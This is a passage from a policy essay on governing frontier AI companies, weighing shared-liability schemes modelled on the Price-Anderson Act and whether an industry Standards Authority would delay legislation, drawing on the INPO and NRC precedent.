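Congress could also make AI developers share the cost of one another's disasters, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear plant owners. Each company would then have a financial reason to want inspectors inside the others, and to want an insurer that could charge careless companies more. This would create some of the industry pressure that AI companies lack, but agreeing on what counts as an AI accident would be hard, and an insurer would have few past losses from which to set premiums.

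### Would a private body forestall a law?

Critics of an industry body can point to the European companies that offered voluntary agreements to head off legislation. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan reports similar criticism from Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. Two months after the White House accord, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws. This shows little about the accord's effect, because Trump opposed new rules before anyone signed it.

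The leading companies are also asking for legislation while they plan their own authority, so they probably don't intend the authority to prevent legislation. But legislators could still treat it as a reason to wait.

INPO's accreditation of training is the best evidence here, and it only partly supports the critics. The scheme helped persuade the NRC to put off a binding rule for years. But Congress had already ordered the agency to act, Public Citizen could sue when it did not, and the industry's programmes then made the rule easy to write. Congress has given no such order to back the proposed Standards Authority. It could do so without first settling every technical question, by ordering a federal agency to adopt the authority's standards or write better ones by a fixed date. The agency would also have to enforce them against every frontier developer, including any that had refused to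 join.
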